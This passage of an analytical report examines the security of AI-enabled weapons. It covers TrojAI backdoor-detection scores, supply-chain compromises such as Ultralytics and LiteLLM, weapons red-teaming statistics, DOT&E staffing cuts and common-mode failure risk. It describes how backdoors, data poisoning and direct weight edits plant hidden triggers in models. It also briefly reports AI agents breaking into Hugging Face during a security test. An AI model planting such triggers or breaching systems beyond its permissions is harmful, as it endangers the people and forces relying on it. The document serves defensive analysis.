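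The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the model's weights. It is quick but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion takes each label in turn and searches for a small change that would make the model assign that label to many different clean images. A normal model should require a large change, so if a tiny one is enough, the detector reports a likely backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method, but it needs far more computing and relies on the trigger being small and consistent.

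The table gives the best trigger-inversion scores that Reese and colleagues list for six of the rounds. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Task of the models | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
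| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Generating text | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These are good results, especially for finding objects, which is close to what the drone's model does. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because that round had only 12 test models.

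A buyer would also face different odds. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, nine out of ten alarms would be correct. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the share of correct alarms would be

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999)

or about 0.9 per cent, so more than 100 alarms would be false for each correct one. An army that buys a few models a year could afford to investigate every alarm, but a repository with millions of models could not.

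False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models have weaknesses too. A model whose training pictures always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans and note that an attacker can exploit them like planted ones. If every training image of an ambulance showed it on a paved road, an enemy might protect its tanks by parking them on paved roads, where the model could mistake them for ambulances. The risk to the drone's owner is much the same whether or not someone planted the flaw, but a planted flaw may be a reason to distrust the supplier.

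Detectors also overfitted to the models they were trained on. Several image detectors that did well in one round did poorly on models from another. In the text-generation round, the testers took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less often than the official rules required. The worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, a similar change lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so less reliable backdoors are not always hard to find.

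Removing a backdoor is even harder. The best image method that Reese and colleagues compare cut the attack success rate to 7 per cent and kept 96 per cent accuracy on clean images. But its developers had used 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors, and a drone's buyer would rarely have such a collection. The report calls complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains. Discarding a suspect model and training a new one is safer, if the buyer can afford it and still trusts the training data.

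### Attacks through packages and model files

So far, attackers have mostly gone after the software around models. In December 2024, attackers added code that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers to Ultralytics, a popular free package whose YOLO models find and label objects in images, much as the drone's model does. They tampered with the automated build process, so the altered versions came out through the project's normal channel while its public source code stayed clean. The maintainers withdrew the bad versions, but two more appeared within days, apparently published with a stolen credential.

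There is no public evidence that anyone altered the YOLO models themselves. But a drone maker that had installed one of those versions would have been running an intruder's program on the machines that held its training images and weights. The attackers seem to have wanted only money. A spy with the same access could have copied the weights or relabelled some of the images.

Model files can also carry malicious code. Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, had more than 2.5 million of them by February 2026, according to Melina Beykou's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions that run as soon as somebody opens the file. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face that abused this feature, and Smith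 and Ingram report that others turned up in early 2025. Formats that store only numbers prevent this attack, but the numbers can still contain a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues also describe researchers who gained access to private models on Hugging Face by exploiting weak separation between customers. OpenAI has acknowledged that AI agents in one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face itself in July 2026.

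Training data has a similar weakness. The pictures in some large image collections are hosted on many separate websites, and users download them from there. If one site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and supply different pictures. A manufacturer can keep out substituted pictures by recording a digest of each picture when it first checks the collection and comparing later downloads against it. This works because pictures, unlike trained weights, do not have to be produced again.

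Early in 2026 attackers published a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a tool that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. The backdoor was hidden code that stole cloud credentials and login keys, not a hidden behavior in a model. Cesarano and Monperrus trace it to a compromised component in the process that built and published the tool. A customer that wants to switch easily between vendors, as the Pentagon does, needs some software of this kind, and whoever controls that software may obtain the keys to several vendors' services at once.

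Cesarano and Monperrus also measured how much code a typical AI system depends on. They chose 48 widely used free projects and followed all their dependencies, which came to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, compared with about 10,000 lines in the first release of the seL4 kernel. The cloud service that trains a drone's model could easily depend on thousands of these packages, though no drone needs all 48 projects and little of this code would run on the aircraft.

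### Intrusion compared with attacks on the model

Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, argue that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on its model. The known incidents support this argument. The attackers who compromised Ultralytics and LiteLLM, and those behind the malicious files, stole credentials or ran code without needing to understand how a model learns. An intruder can make the drone miss tanks with a single edit that raises the threshold in its settings file.

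Their claim, however, holds only "assuming cyber access", and getting that access is the hardest part of attacking a weapon. Enemy soldiers who cannot reach the manufacturer's network can still put a net, a sticker or paint on a vehicle. They may not need a calculated pattern, since ordinary camouflage also confuses recognition models.

The altered threshold would show up in the first test on ordinary images, but a backdoor would pass that test. The backdoor would also survive the removal of the intruder's software and possibly several rounds of retraining. An intelligence service that expects a war in three years might therefore accept the extra work of planting one, while a service that needs results next week would change the settings.

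An attacker may combine the two. Reese and colleagues describe a method for editing a language model's weights directly, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with a success rate near 100%. The attacker needs access to the weights file, so signatures and strict access rules would stop this attack once the manufacturer has signed the weights. An employee who can alter the model before it is signed is harder to stop. According to press reports that Reese and colleagues cite, an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code, though few details are public.

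Most weapons makers should therefore first protect their accounts, build servers and suppliers, as any software company needs to. This would stop the attacks that criminals and spies already carry out and remove the easiest ways to plant a backdoor. It would not stop adversarial examples in the field, which require testing against real vehicles with real disguises.

There is no publicly known backdoor in a fielded weapon's AI model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, and that TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems when run on models from public repositories. They were writing about AI in general, and outsiders cannot scan the models inside weapons. An army that found a backdoor would probably keep it secret, and an army that tested its models only on images without the trigger would not find one.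 The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare among public models, but very weak evidence that they are rare in weapons.

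## What security tests of weapons show

Outsiders cannot scan the models inside weapons, but armed forces test their own weapons by paying people to attack them, and the United States has published some of the results. These results are the most direct evidence of how well weapons resist intruders, although a failed attack proves much less than a successful one.

### How a red team attacks a weapon

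A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, as the HACMS testers did with the quadcopter and the helicopter. The Pentagon usually tests a weapon in two stages. In the first, a cooperative assessment, the testers work with the weapon's engineers to find as many flaws as they can. In the second, an adversarial assessment, they act as an enemy would while an ordinary crew attempts a mission. They record whether the crew notices them and whether the mission fails.

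On the armed drone, the first stage might reveal that the maintenance laptop still accepts a factory password. The second stage would show whether testers with that password could ground the drone before anyone noticed.

Security tests can come after a weapon is already in service, as they did for the Navy's LRASM, an anti-ship missile that locates its target with its own sensors. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), fighter jets fired seven of the missiles at a moving target in March 2025. The cooperative cyber assessment of the version they fired followed in May, and the Navy expected to hold the adversarial one in the last three months of the year.

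Before a test, the weapon's owner and the testers agree on what the testers may touch. The drone's owner might forbid attacks on the cloud service because other units depend on it. If the testers then fail to break in, their result covers only the radio link and the laptop, but a real intelligence service could also attack the cloud service.

A test that finds no flaw therefore shows only that those particular testers found none with the tools, time and access they had. Only a proof covering every possible attack could show that there are no flaws, but a single successful break-in is enough to show that one exists.

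### What 20 failed attempts prove

Suppose each attempt to break into the drone has the same chance, p, of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with n failures, statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A drone that attackers could enter on about 14 per cent of attempts, or one in seven, would still have a one-in-20 chance of passing a test of 20 attempts. An enemy who made 20 attempts against such a drone would have a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

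| Failed attempts in the test | Highest success rate per attempt (95% limit) | Chance that an enemy with 20 attempts gets in at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 60 | 5% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |

The top row applies to every method the testers did not try. If they attacked the radio link 20 times and never attacked the cloud service, the limit is 14 per cent for the radio link and 100 per cent for the cloud service, and the enemy can attack either one.

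Real attempts are rarely independent either. Testers who send the same overlong radio message 20 times learn little after the first, and a team that knows radios well but little about cloud systems will keep missing the same kinds of flaws. The true limit is therefore higher than the one the formula gives. An owner learns more by hiring a second team with different skills, or by giving the testers a head start, such as the administrator rights that the HACMS testers had.

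A test result also applies only to the version of the software that the testers attacked. If a drone receives a new AI model every month, it soon differs partly from the one they tested. Even on the right version, the testers will miss a backdoor in the model unless they happen to give it the input that triggers the backdoor.

### American weapons tests from 2012 to 2021

For years, testers who tried to break into American weapons usually succeeded. In 2018 GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined from 2012 to 2017. They used mostly simple tools. One two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

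Developers did not always fix the flaws that testers found. In one case they had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Some programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed test results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, since the Pentagon had not tested every weapon and its testers did not imitate the most capable enemies. GAO did not name the weapons, so the public cannot check which still have these flaws.

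Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found some improvement. The programmes it examined had carried out or planned more cyber tests during development than earlier programmes had. But three of the five programmes had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies, so if a red team finds flaws, the government may have to pay for the repairs or accept the risk.

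GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps tell their programmes how to write such requirements. The Army issued guidance in March 2022. In May 2026 Navy officials said they expected to finish guidance for both the Navy and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO's recommendation.

Both reviews cover ordinary weapons software. Many of the tests are around ten years old, so they are poor evidence of how secure a weapon is today. They are more useful as evidence that a weapons programme can reach a late stage of development with flaws that a small team finds in a day.

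### The 12 systems of fiscal 2025

Part of DOT&E's job is to judge whether a system is survivable, meaning that it can withstand the attacks it would meet in combat, including gunfire, missiles, jamming, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. According to its latest annual report, DOT&E reached a judgement on 12 systems in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It found six survivable, four not survivable and two partly survivable, and it named vulnerabilities to cyberattack as the main reason for the shortfalls.

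Over the previous nine years, the office had judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 per cent. Twelve systems are too few to establish that the rise to 50 per cent reflects progress. If the underlying share were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would be judged survivable by chance in about one year in eight.

The 12 systems were not a random sample either. The office was overseeing 173 systems at the end of September 2025 and reported on those that had reached a suitable stage of testing. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, it lacked the data to fully judge at least one aspect of performance. It does not give separate results for AI-enabled weapons, so nobody can tell from these figures whether a trained model makes a weapon harder to protect.

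DOT&E considered testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The limitations it lists include safety restrictions, tested versions that differed from the ones in service, and networks or subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. When off-limits networks or subsystems distort the results, they almost always make a system look more survivable than it is.

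DOT&E recommended cyber assessments of supply chains and software factories. Software factories are shared systems, such as the Air Force's Platform One, that programmers use to build and release code. Testers who attack only the finished weapon would miss an intruder on the build server, just as SolarWinds' customers missed the intruder on that company's build server. DOT&E also wants the armed forces to keep collecting cyber data after a weapon enters service.

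The public version omits the details that an engineer would most want. For the MQ-4C Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, DOT&E discloses only that an initial assessment of the drone's resistance to cyberattack is in a classified report from May 2025. Its judgement of a new jamming pod carried by Navy aircraft is also classified, though it discloses that the judgement drew on a review of supply-chain security and on cyber tests during development. The public version does not disclose whether testers got into either system.

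### Attacks on networks and on AI

DOT&E also pays red teams to attack military networks, mostly during exercises. Its Cyber Assessment Program supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025. The most encouraging finding was that the red teams had more difficulty getting into networks and staying there. Defences may have improved, or the testers may have fallen behind, and DOT&E says that the teams need more resources.

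The other findings resemble recent break-ins. The military's growing use of shared cloud services has concentrated the risks of several missions in one place, and connections between networks make a local flaw more dangerous. In nine missions, testers tried to physically enter secure buildings, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would have let an enemy reach the computers inside. Six assessments of the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting information among the services, revealed potential vulnerabilities early enough for the developers to start fixing them.

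Exercises also limited the testers, because commanders wanted their troops to complete the training and generally allowed only controlled, low-impact attacks. An exercise may therefore show how an intruder gets in but understate the damage that would follow. DOT&E partly compensates with campaigns in which testers stay on a network for long periods, as spies do. It ran six during the year.

DOT&E's work on AI was at an earlier stage. In October 2024, its Cyber Assessment Program took part in an event at a Navy research centre that pitted AI attack tools against AI defence tools. The program also held three working groups on methods and tools for red teams that specialise in AI. DOT&E describes these activities but gives no success rates and names no weaknesses in any AI-enabled system. It reports that a task from the Senate Armed Services Committee, on how to test whether AI systems are survivable,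 is complete. It also wants its cyber testers to have more expertise in machine learning.

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. Methods of interest include poisoning data, stealing models and using physical patches to mislead cameras. Such a team would fill a gap, since ordinary red teams mostly attack the networks around a model.

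The statistics of failed attempts also apply to these tests. Suppose a red team hangs a patterned net over a tank, and the drone's model recognises the tank on all 20 passes. The model might still miss it on up to 14 per cent of passes, and the result holds only for that net in similar light and weather. For its results to be useful to a buyer, the team would have to state how many times it tried each disguise and whether it had a copy of the model's weights when designing the disguises.

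### The Army's command network

A US Army memo gives a rare view of a military system's security early in development. Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is software that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders and gives them current data. Anduril received a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo on 5 September 2025. The memo describes "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls" in the platform.

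*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (Stone, 2025) reports that the memo concluded the Army should treat the prototype as very high risk. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control what each user saw or observe what users were doing, and Stone quotes him as adding that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, any authorised user had unrestricted access to data, the system kept no log of activity, and several third-party applications had serious vulnerabilities.

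On a system that held the armed drone's target list, these gaps would make each other worse. A thief with one ordinary user's password could read everything. If the thief could also change the list, the owner would have no record of who did it. State Department staff noticed the Chinese intrusion in 2023 only because they had logs to check.

The Army and the companies replied that the memo was out of date. Particle.news reports that Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said his staff had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work. Anduril said the memo described an earlier state of the system. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which is consistent with the memo because the serious vulnerabilities described there were in third-party applications.

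Early prototypes often lack access controls, and a review is meant to find this out before soldiers depend on the system. The memo was a security assessment, not a red-team test, and it did not allege that an intruder had got in. But the assurances that the gaps were closed came from the organisations responsible for the system. A red team that tried to exploit the same gaps would provide better evidence.

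The Army has since moved ahead, choosing Anduril, with Palantir, in June 2026 to provide the system's common data layer. Breaking Defense called the contract the first major award beyond the prototype. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, an article about a large exercise in July, describes NGC2 as "ready to scale". The exercise was about helping commanders decide faster, which a system can do well even if it lets an intruder watch.

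### Cuts at the test office

The office that would oversee such tests, DOT&E, has become much smaller. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to drop redundant functions and any that the law did not require, and to reduce its civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). He estimated in his memo that this would save more than $300 million a year.

According to GAO figures in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. That is about two programmes per post before the cuts and nearly six afterwards, not counting military staff. In Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 173 is the number of programmes before the cuts, from which DOT&E removed 90. But DOT&E's annual report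 gives 173 for the end of September 2025, four months after Hegseth's order, so the letter's figures are more likely to be right.

Some removals were routine. Staff told GAO that some programmes had ended or merged, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. The services still test the removed programmes themselves, but without an independent office that can reject a weak test plan and report to Congress when a weapon performs badly.

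The letter's signatories are critics of Hegseth, but its most serious points come from GAO. The auditors found a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The remaining staff had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support, and for about two months the staff could not use the central store of test data that the contractor managed.

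According to DOT&E's annual report, a Pentagon test agency assessed the cybersecurity of the department's office software in August 2025, but DOT&E had too few staff to observe the assessment.

Weapons on the Pentagon's fast purchasing route may receive even less scrutiny. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such projects, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff warned that the military services could use the route to avoid legally required tests. New AI-enabled weapons are obvious candidates for the fast route because the Pentagon wants them quickly.

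### The removal of past test reports

Outsiders can also see less of what the testers find. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*. The office moved them to a secure network that requires a military access card. The Pentagon argued that automated tools can now combine scattered public facts. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports* attributes this argument to a fear that other countries could use AI to find vulnerabilities in American weapons.

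The argument has some force. One report might mention that the Navy has postponed a cyber test, another that a missile uses a certain supplier, and a third that the supplier's software failed elsewhere. An analyst could always have connected such facts, but a language model can search thousands of pages for them in minutes.

It is much less convincing for reports that have been public for years, because any competent intelligence service will have kept copies. The Pentagon also left many of the files in place when it took down the pages that linked to them, Responsible Statecraft reported. This made the reports harder to find mainly for ordinary readers, not spies. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, said the files were still there on 17 August and published its own copies.

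Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote the letter to Hegseth, which also demanded that he restore the reports. They point out that the law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version without restrictions on sharing it. The passage they quote does not mention a public website, so the Pentagon might be able to comply and still leave the public to get the reports from members of Congress. The Pentagon also took the reports offline for a time after the September 2001 attacks, but it gave journalists paper copies.

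Whether to publish future reports is harder to decide, because an enemy does not have them yet. Withholding them completely would hide yearly totals that are of little use to an attacker, such as the six survivable systems out of 12 in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon could publish the totals, the number of attempts and the parts that were off-limits without naming any weapon, much as GAO did in 2018.

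## Does the record show that AI-enabled weapons cannot be secured?

Because so few weapons tests are public, most outsiders who doubt the security of AI-enabled weapons argue from what attackers have done to other software. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable attackers have repeatedly defeated software that its owners had good reason to trust.
2. AI-enabled weapons depend on the same kinds of trust, and they add trained models, which are harder to check than ordinary code.
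3. Rival states have strong reasons to attack these weapons.
4. One compromise can affect a whole fleet.
5. Armed forces should therefore presume that such weapons are open to compromise.

Presuming this means planning as if an attacker could get in until someone produces specific evidence to the contrary. The burden of proof is then on whoever claims the weapon is secure.

The four premises do not establish that armed forces should not field AI-enabled weapons, though some people draw that conclusion. Armies use radios that an enemy can jam and lorries that an enemy can capture because they expect to gain more than they lose. A case against fielding AI-enabled weapons also needs premises about how much harm a compromised weapon could do and what the army would use instead.

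### One update for 1,000 drones

Suppose an army owns 1,000 of the armed drones. In one scenario, an attacker has to tamper with each drone separately, perhaps in a warehouse, and has a 1 per cent chance of success with each, independently of the others. In the other scenario, all the drones install the same update, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker has altered it. The expected number of compromised drones is the same:

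Separate attacks: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Shared update: 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10

The risks are nevertheless very different.

| Outcome | Separate attacks | Shared update |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | 10 drones | 10 drones |
| Chance of losing none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than 20 | 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

The average cost of replacing drones is the same in both scenarios, but suppose the army's war plan needs 900 working drones. Separate attacks would almost never ruin the plan, because more than 100 would have to succeed and the usual number is between 4 and 16. The shared update would ruin it one time in 100.

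Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many units at once because they share a component. It can happen without an attacker, as it did in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing when the drones fail. An accidental fault will probably appear in peacetime, when the army can safely ground its drones for a week, but an enemy can wait until the drones are needed. The risk also accumulates with each update. If the army installs 12 updates a year and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious update in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent.

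These percentages are invented, and a real attacker might not reach every drone. If only 400 of the 1,000 had installed the altered update when the attack began, the army would lose at most 400. The SolarWinds intruders chose to pursue only a small fraction of the customers who could have received their code, but whoever attacked Viasat's modems chose to disable tens of thousands at once. A shared update system also helps the defender, who can repair the whole fleet with one fix.

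Any weapons that take the same update have this problem, whether or not they use AI. A trained model adds another shared weakness, which an enemy can exploit without tampering with the update. If every drone carries the same weights, a camouflage net that hides a tank from one of them will probably hide it from the rest.

### Break-ins and defences that nobody reports

Public cases are mostly failures of defence because a successful defence rarely makes the news. The attacker gives up, and the owner may never know that anybody tried. Suppose a researcher finds 50 break-ins by skilled attackers. The defences failed half the time if those attackers made 100 attempts, but only once in 2,000 attempts if they made 100,000. The researcher cannot calculate the failure rate without knowing the number of attempts.

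Owners cannot easily supply the missing number of attempted attacks, because they do not agree on what counts as an attempt. Cloud One's managers counted about 10 million a year. With so many, most were probably automated scans, which have little in common with a two-year operation by an intelligence service.

This objection rules out any claim that most well-defended systems eventually fall. It does less damage to the argument from precedent, which requires only that capable attackers sometimes succeed and can keep trying. At one success in 2,000, a service that made 1,000 independent attempts would get in at least once with a probability of

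1 − (1 − 1/2000)¹⁰⁰⁰

or about 39 per cent.

The public record also leaves out intrusions that nobody has noticed. An engineer found the XZ Utils back door by chance, and the SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about eight months. Defenders must have missed other intrusions, but nobody can count them, so it is impossible to tell whether the public cases make software look weaker or stronger than it is.

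Weapons tests avoid part of this problem because officials choose the weapon before they know whether testers can break into it. GAO reported serious flaws in nearly all the weapons tested from 2012 to 2017. Those results support the presumption better than stories about hacked phones do, although the tests are old and covered only some weapons.

### Exceptions for verified software

Most of the public cases involve software that was hardened but not formally verified, so an attack on an iPhone is poor evidence about a drone that runs the verified seL4 kernel. The best direct evidence favours the defender, since the HACMS red team could not disrupt the flight of either aircraft, even from inside one software compartment.

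But only a small part of a weapon is like that kernel. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three US workshops, concludes that autonomous systems depend on a deep supply chain and open-source software that their developers cannot control. The systems inherit the flaws of these parts, and joining parts with different functions may create new flaws. The report also warns that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. For example, a proof about the drone's memory would need rechecking if the manufacturer replaced the radio chip, because the new chip might be able to write to memory directly.

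The right response is to make exceptions to the presumption one claim at a time. The drone's owner could reasonably stop presuming that an intruder in the vision compartment can crash the aircraft, because there is a proof that the intruder cannot, and that claim has been seriously tested. The owner would have no such grounds for trusting the label on the operator's screen.

### Weapons without AI and the people who use them

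In the tests GAO reviewed, Pentagon test teams broke into ordinary weapons software, not trained models. A ban on every weapon that can be compromised would also rule out most modern missiles, ships and aircraft. The useful comparison is between an AI-enabled weapon and the weapon the army would otherwise use.

AI can reduce some security risks while adding others. A drone that recognises targets by itself can operate without a video link that an enemy could jam, but its owner has to trust the training data, the model weights and everyone who could have altered them.

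Automation is also much older than current AI models. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that armed forces have used rule-based systems for decades, including in nuclear operations. These systems follow rules that programmers wrote in advance, so they can be very reliable in predictable settings but often do badly in new ones. Horowitz and colleagues considered machine learning too immature to perform high-risk tasks without human control, because attackers can feed a model false inputs or poison its training data.

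Both weaknesses remain. TrojAI's researchers found no reliable way to remove hidden triggers completely. Horowitz and colleagues were less accurate about governments. They thought risk-averse bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt machine learning, especially for nuclear operations. The Pentagon now wants new commercial models within 30 days of their release, although that order does not show that anyone has put such a model in charge of a nuclear task.

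People are not a perfectly secure alternative to AI. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Soldiers can also take bribes, believe forged orders or give in to threats against their families.

But people tend to fail more independently than copies of a program. An enemy who wanted 1,000 soldiers to attack the wrong village would have to deceive or corrupt many of them, and any one of them might refuse or report it. A thousand drones running the same altered software would all attack it. The difference shrinks when people rely on the same source of information. For example, the Bybit employees who approved the theft were all looking at the same altered website.

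A government that distrusts its soldiers may see a weapon's obedience as an advantage. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could keep control. The regime would have fewer officers to worry about, but anyone who stole one of those agents' credentials would have far more power.

### The short effects of cyberattacks in war

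Rivals who want to disable each other's weapons may still decide that hacking is a poor way to do it. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence for this view in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, although they expect AI to change the situation. Cyberattacks accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, and Caracas briefly lost electricity as US forces entered Venezuela. In both cases the attacker was much stronger than the victim, and troops decided the outcome. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its first cyberattacks on communications and energy were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly.

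Bahrami and colleagues attribute this partly to what the researcher Lennart Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma. Attackers want speed, intensity and control, but improving one usually weakens the others. An enemy in a hurry might crash a few drones with a flaw it already knows, but it would need to spend months undetected inside the update service to take over the whole fleet at a chosen time. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board similarly wrote in 2017 that nobody could store cyber weapons like guided bombs and be confident that they would work when needed.

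An attacker who waits to use their access may lose it. If each update has a 10 per cent chance of closing the attacker's way in, and the drones are updated monthly, the chance that it is still open after two years is 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent. If they are updated once a year, the chance is 0.9², or 81 per cent. An army that rarely updates its weapons therefore makes it easier for its enemies to plan attacks that depend on keeping their access.

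All this weakens the premise about motives, since a commander with a reliable jammer or missile may prefer to use it. But attackers still have a motive, because even a brief effect on a weapon may be enough. A city can recover from a six-hour power cut, but an army whose drones are grounded for the first six hours of an invasion may lose territory it cannot retake. If an altered target list sends drones to a hospital, correcting the list afterwards will not undo the harm to patients.

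Bahrami and colleagues argue that human labour used to limit how fast attackers could study targets and write exploits, and how many operations they could run at once. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose crews can repair 50 drones a day. They can keep up with attackers who disable 40 a day, but if AI lets the attackers disable 100, the backlog grows by 50 a day and the whole fleet is out of action in about three weeks.

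The two lead authors work for Dreadnode and Cisco, which sell security products, so they have an interest in the threat being large. Their argument is convincing for tasks limited by skilled labour, such as finding flaws, but weaker elsewhere. A program that writes exploits in minutes still cannot reach a drone that is switched off in a warehouse, and a commander would find it hard to know before the battle whether the attack had worked.

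Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and they can start before the weapon is in service. This may considerably reduce the chance of a compromise, but it would not make a shared failure less damaging. For 1,000 drones that receive the same update, halving the risk of a malicious update from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would cut expected losses from 10 drones to 5, but a malicious update would still reach all 1,000. If the manufacturer and its suppliers all used the same model to check their code, their checks would miss the same flaws.

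### When the risk is worth taking

Let b be the benefit of fielding a weapon that works as intended and h the harm if an attacker compromises it, both measured against the weapon the army would use otherwise. If p is the chance of a compromise, fielding is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p)b > ph, or p < b / (b + h)

The army can accept any p below 50 per cent if the harm h equals the benefit b, but p must be below 1 per cent if the harm is 99 times the benefit. Two people who agree about the hacking record can therefore disagree about a weapon if they assign different values to b and h.

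The formula also shows why not knowing the failure rate matters more for some weapons than others. An unarmed drone that looks for damaged vehicles might be worth having even if p were 20 per cent, so its owner does not need to know p precisely. The owner of a nuclear weapon would have to show that p was extremely small, and nothing in the public record could establish that.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for similar bans, including on systems people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, also quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which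 counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

Supporters of the bans mostly object to machines making decisions about life and death, rather than to the risk of hacking, and they would still object if the machines were perfectly secure. The bans would also miss many AI-enabled weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. An armed drone whose operator approves every attack would fall outside that description, as would software that only recommends targets to a headquarters, but an attacker could still compromise either one.

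Horowitz and colleagues come close to arguing that AI-enabled weapons should be limited to uses where a compromise is tolerable. They accept that automation can reduce accidents in nuclear operations and give leaders more time to decide, but they warn that attackers could hack an uncrewed aircraft or submarine carrying nuclear weapons. Topcu and colleagues argue that governments may block useful technology and leave society exposed to future shocks if they demand too much assurance, but endanger the public now if they demand too little.

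The difficulty is deciding what is tolerable, and for whom. A commander may tolerate losing 50 cheap drones, but people living under their flight path may not if the drones are armed. A model's use may also change. An army could buy one to sort photographs and be using it to suggest targets a year later, without repeating the security review.

One position is to **field AI-enabled weapons quickly and accept the risk**. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is the clearest example. The argument against delay is that soldiers will die if an enemy fields effective drones before they have them, and that an army learns about some flaws only by using a weapon. In the formula, this implies that b is very large.

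That may be true in a war like Ukraine's, where an army without drones would soon be in serious trouble. It is less obvious in peacetime, when waiting a few months for a test does little harm. Supporters of speed also tend to focus on the benefit to their own forces and give less weight to civilians abroad, who would suffer much of the harm if an attacker redirected the weapons.

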